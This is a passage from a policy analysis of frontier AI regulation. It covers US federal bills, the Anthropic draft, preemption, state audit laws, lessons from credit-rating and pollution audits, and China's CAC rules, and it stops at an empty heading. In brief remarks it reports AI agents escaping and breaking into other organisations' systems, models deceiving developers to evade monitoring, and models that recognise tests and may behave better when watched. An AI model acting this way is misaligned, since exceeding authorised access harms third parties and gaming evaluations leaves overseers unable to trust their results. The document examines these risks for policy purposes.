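Going to a judge might not add much delay. Federal courts can grant temporary orders within days or even hours, and Commerce could apply for one as soon as it had the company's incident report. The evaluator's deadline is harder to defend. An evaluator that saw the danger on day 5 could lawfully say nothing for another four weeks, because its 72 hours would start only when the review ended. Congress could fix this by starting the 72 hours when the evaluator reaches its conclusion, as the FRONTIER Act does.

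If the worst plausible outcome were $600 million in damage and 30 serious injuries, Commerce would receive reports under both bills but could not use either bill's emergency power to suspend the model. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on the scale of the thresholds. Both tests cover possible future harm, though, so officials could rely on what an escape might lead to next. They would have little more than a forecast to persuade a judge or defend their own finding.

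### When a regulated company drafts the statute

Anthropic knows things that legislators would struggle to learn elsewhere, such as how long a serious evaluation takes and how an escaped agent behaves. It is also the only large American developer to have withdrawn its models at about 90 minutes' notice under a government order. Lawmakers who have never seen such an order carried out could easily write one that no company can obey.

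Anthropic can fairly say that its draft asks for more than most of the industry has accepted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's framework included fines that were tied to global revenue and would rise with repeated violations. The draft's whistleblower protection fills a gap in the FRONTIER Act. There is also a good argument for involving a judge, because a commerce secretary who can shut down a product without court approval can use that threat in unrelated disputes with its maker.

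Critics object that the thresholds are high and that a company subject to the law wrote them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Several other clauses would also help Anthropic. The draft's bar on action by other agencies appears broader than the FRONTIER Act's, which applies only to orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic might cite the draft's bar against another export order like the one in June. The draft would also replace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Anthropic already publishes safety plans and reports on its models, so those duties would be less of a burden for it than for a rival starting from nothing.

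A company's interest in a clause is a reason to let others see the text early, even though it doesn't make the clause wrong. Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft and changed it after criticism, while the public learned of Anthropic's draft from a leak. If the judge clause ends up in a federal statute, researchers could at least start from the leaked draft when applying Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

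Anthropic may already have delayed another bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was close to proposing one on the risks of advanced AI with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk, which was relaying a report by the news outlet Punchbowl based on unnamed sources.

### Preemption of state law

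Above all, the industry wants a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. This estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

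Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Trump tried to bypass Congress that December with an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and that the bill died in that chamber.

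In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement suggesting that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the moratorium. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, though a state might argue that a law it has already passed imposes nothing "new".

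The clause also has no start date of its own, so it would presumably stop states from enforcing comparable rules as soon as the Act became law, even though large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework and arrange their first audit.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the June draft's preemption clause to challenge state laws in court.

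On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. She has not published the full text. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, and often neither would be stricter in every respect. Fiefia's Utah bill gave developers 15 days to report an incident, longer than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but it gave whistleblowers a right to sue. A court could compare the two laws clause by clause and keep the stricter parts of each, or judge each law as a whole. Combining the stricter parts protects the public better, but a company operating nationally would have to follow a mixture of federal and state rules, much as it does now.

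Anthropic's position on preemption has changed. In 2025 it lobbied members of Congress to vote against overriding state AI rules (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* finds the October draft inconsistent with that statement. The two are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law, which Anthropic is not well placed to judge.

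### Charters, bans and shutdown orders

Both main bills let companies build and release models until someone finds a danger. Other members of Congress would require companies to get permission first or would begin with a ban. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed federal charters for AI developers. A charter is a licence to operate, like a national bank's, so a company without one could not operate even if nobody had shown its models to be dangerous.

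In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems this summer, so the ban could apply to existing models if they only have to meet one criterion.

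Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored that bill, plans another that would ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting their systems down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown once a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act earlier. The bills would also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act makes section 8 the only route for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly refers to it. Unless Lieu adds such a reference, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order meant to prevent further harm.

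### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They are four short of the 60 senators needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto whatever passes. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reported that in March his administration asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI broadly. Trump might tolerate the FRONTIER Act's office because it would sit inside an existing department and cover only catastrophic risk. He would find it harder to accept a federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in place.

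Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Besides making federal law a floor for state rules, her version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The floor should make the bill easier for Democrats to support. Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". But the floor also removes much of what the industry hoped to get in return for audits.

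Committee politics could slow all the bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, while some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

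## California, New York and Illinois: laws that rely on private auditors

Three states have frontier AI laws. California's has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a federal statute overrides them. All three require large developers to publish and follow a plan for avoiding catastrophes. None lets officials test a model or delay its release. The states rely on a developer's own reports to check whether it is following its plan and, increasingly, on third-party auditors, which are nominally independent private organisations that check developers' safety claims or compliance. So far, only Illinois requires an audit.

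### What the three laws have in common

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, set the pattern for these laws. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which safeguards they apply, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

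The developer decides most of what its framework contains, including the level of capability at which a model counts as dangerous. The law then requires the developer to follow that framework.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California and Illinois use the same definition. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so laws like these might not have required a report, though the federal FRONTIER Act probably would have.

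| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
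| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and they are small. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.015% for one with $20 billion. New York's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

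### Who can change the rules

Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The Office of Emergency Services has a narrow rule-making power, which lets it accept a federal incident-reporting regime in place of the state's.

New York's new office has much more freedom. It can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information after an incident. Because the law's preceding sentence gives the office a general power to make rules, a developer would have only a weak argument that it can consider such requirements but not impose them. The office cannot raise the penalties or change the computing threshold, but it can recommend amendments to them in a yearly report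 that begins in 2028.

Large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares, which gives it a steady income that the FRONTIER Act's office would largely lack. They must also file a statement that names their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. A company without a current statement may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York, but the Act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete one, so this is registration rather than licensing. After a hearing, the office can charge a company that fails to file any fees it owes plus $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer would hardly notice.

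Governor Kathy Hochul had a large part in deciding what the New York office would enforce. When she signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed a replacement text that closely follows California's law. The final penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature's version had allowed.

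Illinois's emergency management agency can issue guidance and must recommend updates to the legislature every year from 2029. It can also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal regime. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, unlike in California and New York, such a regime must include independent audits.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

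The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) adds that the developer must give the auditor access to relevant materials. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements or materially deviated from them, and describes its internal controls, the audit methods and any conflicts of interest.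 The lead auditor signs the report.

The audit covers the part of the law on frameworks, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. An auditor would therefore check whether a developer has a procedure for identifying incidents, but would not have to confirm that the developer has reported every incident to the state.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy, according to Morrison Foerster. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards. To obtain the full version, officials would need a reason to suspect that a redaction hides something important, and they would have to use other legal powers.

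The attorney general can use an unfavorable audit as evidence in a lawsuit, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty. The audit itself does not stop a model or trigger a fine. As under the FRONTIER Act, a company that promised little could pass its audit easily, unless the auditor or the attorney general decided that its promises were too vague to meet the statute.

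### California's verifiers and registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors of AI companies. SB 813 creates a mark of quality for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register that auditors must join. Neither law requires any company to be audited. The state's Government Operations Agency administers both.

The signed text of SB 813 gives the agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become an "independent verification organization" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants will have to show their expertise and describe the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess a model's risks, employ qualified staff, manage conflicts of interest and remain free from the control of the company they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for instance over a conflict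 of interest or a misleading report.

Working groups will help the agency identify standards. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so companies will help set the standards for their own assessment. Including competitors may stop one company from shaping a standard around its own methods, but it offers less protection against a standard that suits them all.

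Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding. The report doesn't have to include what the verifier found at any company, so California may not learn which models worried its verifiers.

AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which would include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by paying a fee and submitting its contact details, any certifications, and a description of its services and methods. It doesn't have to pass an examination. A verifier that also audits compliance will need both the designation and the registration.

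The rules on conduct are stricter than the entry requirements. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work for the client, or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit while employed by the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must disclose anything within the audit's scope that the auditors could not examine, including gaps in their access. The reports go to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them.

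An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit, so they could apply to the client as soon as their work on it ends.

### What a finding means in a California court

Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an auditor's check of the system under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a hospital sues over an AI agent that deleted patient records. The developer could present the audit as evidence that it had been careful, the hospital could reply that the auditor never tested the agent on live records, and a jury would weigh both. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make the developer liable.

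California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that offered companies the much larger reward of civil immunity for harm from AI that a private organisation had certified. A certificate would have ended the hospital's case before a jury heard it, which would have made a lenient certifier extremely valuable. A 2026 version replaced immunity with a state standards commission, which was also dropped before the final vote. The final law gives developers less reason to hire a verifier, but also less reason to look for a lenient one.

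The campaign group Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill and often helps draft it. Omidyar Network (2026), the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, supported both bills as companions. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, described it as California taking the lead because Washington could not or would not act.

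### Why an auditor has reason to please its client

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the people who rely on the report have no say in the contract. Suppose an auditor works for four AI developers, each of which pays $3 million a year. If a severe report drives one of them away, the auditor loses a quarter of its income until it finds a replacement, and there are few other companies to approach. A lenient report costs the auditor nothing unless someone later shows that the report was wrong.

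Illinois and California both forbid auditors' fees that depend on the result of the audit. That rules out an open bonus for a clean report, but a client can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

Defenders of the arrangement answer that an auditor's reputation is its main asset, since nobody would trust a report from a firm known for selling approval. They add that the client may be best placed to find a specialist who understands its systems and can keep its secrets. Both points have some force, but an auditor can keep its good reputation for years if its errors take that long to emerge, as the history of credit ratings shows.

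Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances would not explain this change, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

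Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that had bundled mortgages into securities could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. A few banks supplied much of this business, so losing one was expensive for an agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Conflicts of interest were not the only cause, since the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

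In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the problem. The SEC did not create an assignment system, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

### The audit regulator created in 2002

A few years earlier, there had been a similar scandal over company accounts. Enron, an American energy company, hid large debts and collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so it risked losing both sources of income if it objected to Enron's accounts.

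Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the SEC's control, the Board registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects a selection of audits and punishes violations. It inspects the largest firms every year. The Act also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to audit clients and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors.

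Congress funded the Board through fees on listed companies but still let each company pay its own auditor. Its remedy was to have the Board inspect audits, and the results suggest that auditors need this oversight. In 2023 the Board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors select many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

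Inspection also fails if the auditor knows what inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect, partly through people the firm had hired from the Board. They then revised some of the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

None of the three states has created anything comparable for AI auditors. California comes closest, but AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. It also refers complaints about them to the state accountancy board. The PCAOB will not oversee AI audits, because its inspections concern financial audits.

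### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether better incentives make auditors honest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a study of factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. As in Illinois, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

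The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants, and randomly put about half of them under new rules. For these plants, three things changed:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, so a plant could not pick a friendly one;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- independent technicians repeated a random sample of the readings, usually soon after the auditor's visit.

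In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The other plants continued under the old system. The researchers had technicians re-measure pollution at some of those plants too, to compare reported and actual levels in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors routinely filed false reports. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, where an invented number would help the client most.

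Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms. Emissions from the plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. This average effect was modest, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most.

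The researchers in Gujarat introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show which one caused the results, and a legislator who copies only one has no evidence from it that one is enough. Auditors who are randomly assigned but not re-checked might be honest but lazy. If they are re-checked but not paid centrally, they might learn to be careful only about what inspectors can measure.

### How the state laws compare

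| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who re-checks the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | The researchers, at random | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Independent technicians, on a random sample |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely |
| New York | The developer, if it hires one | The developer | Nobody routinely |
| California | The developer, if it hires one | The developer | The state may investigate after a complaint |

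Illinois has made audits compulsory without adopting any of the three remedies. Its bans on financial interests and result-based fees address obvious conflicts of interest, and its protection for employees who disclose violations gives the state another source of information. Publishing the reports lets outsiders compare auditors, though redactions may hide the most useful parts. This arrangement is still better than letting a firm's own staff certify its products, because an outside auditor can at least drop the client.

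Having the state emergency management agency pay the auditors would be a fairly small change for Illinois. Large developers already owe the agency a proportionate share of its costs, and the legislature could add audit fees to that charge. But as long as developers chose their own auditors, they could still reward a lenient one by choosing it again the next year.

New York has a similar way of collecting money and requires developers to explain in detail how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The new office could probably require developers to name those third parties and disclose how much they pay them. A rule requiring audits would be harder to justify, because the Act contains no audit requirement for the rule to implement.

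California has the most detailed rules on independence, but it relies on complaints to enforce them. AB 1405 lets the agency investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct. A client that received an undeserved clean audit has no reason to complain, and the public will usually not have seen the audit report. The remaining source of complaints is the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. AB 1405 also lets the agency adopt additional standards of independence, so it could, for example, restore the 12-month ban on joining a client by regulation. For SB 813's verifiers, it could make random re-checks a condition of keeping the designation. Assigning auditors at random would probably need a new statute.

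### How an AI audit differs from a pollution reading

In Gujarat, a technician could re-check an audit by holding a probe in the same chimney and comparing both readings with a legal limit. An AI auditor in Illinois has to judge whether a company "substantially" complied with a document that the company wrote. Two honest auditors could disagree about that, so a re-check that reached a different conclusion would not prove that the first auditor had been lenient. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would also be hard to copy, because there is no true value to measure the report against.

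Some findings in an AI audit can be re-checked, much like a pollution reading. A second team can establish whether the developer ran the tests it promised before a release, whether a safeguard was switched on during a given week, and how many employees could copy the model's weights. Regulators could re-check a random sample of these facts and rely on published reasoning for the broader judgments. Auditors might then focus on the facts that could be re-checked and neglect harder questions, such as whether the tests were any good.

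Measurements are also harder to repeat on AI models. A developer may update a model between the audit and the re-check, so the second team would need a preserved copy of the audited version. A model, unlike a chimney, may also react to being measured. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, both teams could get the same falsely reassuring result.

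Random assignment is harder when there are few developers and few auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and an established pollution-auditing industry. Only a handful of developers exceed the Illinois thresholds, and many of the people able to audit them have worked for one, received funding or free computing from one, or hope to be hired by one. A random draw could still work if the state first approved a list of qualified auditors and excluded those with ties to the developer. But if the list had five auditors and three were excluded, the developer would know that its auditor would be one of the remaining two. Each new auditor would also need access to some of the company's most sensitive secrets, which is a reason to keep the same one for several years rather than draw a new one every year.

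The consequences of an honest report differ too. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off, so factory owners had reason to fear a truthful reading. In Illinois, an auditor's finding can lead to a penalty of $1 million for a first violation. If a published report reveals a serious deviation, the reaction of investors, customers and insurers may hurt the developer more than the penalty, but only if the deviation is still visible after redaction.

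## China: a regulator that writes its own rules

China has no statute devoted to AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), its main AI regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules. The CAC also censors the Chinese internet and serves as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Its AI rules are departmental rules, the Chinese form of delegated rule, and other ministries usually co-sign them.

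A departmental rule can impose new duties only if it implements a law or a decision of the State Council, China's cabinet. The CAC relies on broad laws about cybersecurity and data. The first article of its 2023 measures on generative AI names four of them: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law (Digital Watch, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The legislature passed all four before ChatGPT was released.

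The CAC's departmental rules cannot create a licence. Under a State Council notice of 2021, they also cannot set a fine above 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan where an offence threatens life, health or financial security and has caused harm. The CAC has worked around the ban on creating licences with "filing", which is formally a registration but in practice often determines whether a service can open to the public.

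### From algorithm filing to AI companions

| In force | Subject | What the rules added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Algorithm filing and security assessments |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", or synthetic media | Filing by companies that supply the technology, as well as by those that run the service |
| August 2023 | Generative AI | Duties on training data and output, with assessment and filing for public chatbots |
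| September 2025 | Labelling | Visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's data |
| July 2026 | Human-like AI services | Assessments at launch and as a service grows, and limits on emotional manipulation |

The 2022 rules introduced the test that still determines who must file. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), it covers recommendation services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning those that could influence what people think or bring them together to act. To file, a company describes its algorithm to the CAC and submits its own risk assessment. The 2023 measures applied the same test to generative AI, and nearly any chatbot open to the public meets it.

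The newest rules cover AI companions and other services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers must send an assessment to the provincial branch of the CAC before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The branch reviews these reports on paper once a year and can inspect a company that has skipped its assessment. App stores do some of the enforcement, since they must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it.

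Officials can suspend a service that breaks these rules, or fine the company up to the State Council's limits. Those fines are too small to matter much to a large company, so the CAC's main leverage is its power to suspend services.

### What the amended Cybersecurity Law adds

Larger fines need a statute. In October 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, and added an article on AI. Some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for such an article, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025).

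Most of the new Article 20 provides for state support for AI research, training data and computing power, as Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains. It also refers to ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and security oversight, which The National Law Review's *CAC Issues Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law of China* (2025) describes as "principle-based". The article creates no licence for AI models and no right to test them, but it gives the CAC a firmer basis for its next rule because the CAC can now cite a law that mentions AI.

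The higher fines may matter more. If an ordinary network operator neglects its cybersecurity duties and the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak, the maximum fine is now 2 million yuan, up from 100,000. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum rose from 1 million yuan to 10 million. A companion app that leaked its users' conversations could therefore be fined up to ten times the maximum under the July rules. But these fines are for poor security, so a company that released a dangerous model without suffering a breach might owe nothing under them.

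The amendment also extends the law to any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas the old text covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. An American developer whose AI agent escaped and entered a Chinese company's network could arguably be liable.

### Launching a public chatbot

Under the 2023 measures, a company in China that wants to open a new chatbot to the public must complete a security assessment and a filing. The measures leave out the details, which are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

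The company starts with its training data. It must sample each source before collecting from it and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must sample again after collection and apply the same limit.

The company then builds its own test materials. The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all of them, and must update it monthly. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer. The company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly.

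The assessment samples the data and the question banks, with these minimum results:

| What is checked | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
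| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% applies to the model's answers before any filter removes bad ones, so users should see fewer failures than the test allows.

The company submits its results to the provincial CAC, which examines the application and passes it to the national office. The 2023 measures don't expressly require approval before launch, but the CAC treats the filing as an application for approval. By the end of March 2025 it had accepted filings for 346 generative AI services. A company that builds on a model someone else has already filed usually needs only a simpler local registration. After launch, the company must keep monitoring what users type and repeat its assessment after important updates.

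The standard is legally only a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates. Its test methods, including the pass marks for refusals, are in an appendix "for reference". The drafters expressly wrote the standard for the filing process, which gives it its force. A company could in theory prove its model safe in some other way, but it would have to persuade the officials who decide whether its product can launch. In its introduction, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

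### Companies among the drafters

Companies made up 23 of the 41 organisations that drafted the standard. They included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, all of which offer AI models or services that the standard covers. The rest were universities, research institutes and state bodies, among them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list includes no consumer group or organisation representing writers or artists, although the standard covers copyright and personal data.

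Company influence began earlier. The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document, and Ant Group, which owns the payment service Alipay, claims in AntTech's *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security* that it played a key role in that document. Ant has a commercial reason to present itself as a leader on safety. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) also counts corporate thought leadership among the influences on China's AI rules, alongside face-swapping apps and investigative journalism.

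None of this shows that companies weakened the standard. CSET finds that the final version gives much more detail on good practice than an earlier draft did, for instance on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. But an outsider can't tell which drafter argued for what, whereas participants in the EU's code of practice could at least read minutes of the providers' workshops.

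### How the 2023 draft became milder

The CAC published a draft of its generative AI measures in April 2023 and the final text in July. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version instead requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and drops the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

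Another deleted clause gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat unlawful content. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* tentatively attributes this and similar changes to consultation with industry. Other ministries may also have pushed for them. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six more bodies signed the final measures, including the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy and has good reason to want AI companies to grow.

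The rules on human-like AI also narrowed between the draft and the final version. The CAC's draft of December 2025 covered any product that imitated a person and interacted emotionally with users. The final version covers only continuing interaction and, as Latham & Watkins note, expressly excludes customer service, work assistants and educational services. That exclusion keeps services such as a bank's help desk out of rules meant for AI companions, so it is hard to call it a concession against the public interest. The 2023 exemption for unreleased models is more troubling, because it removed a whole stage of development from the CAC's main AI rules.

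### Fast revision, weak checks

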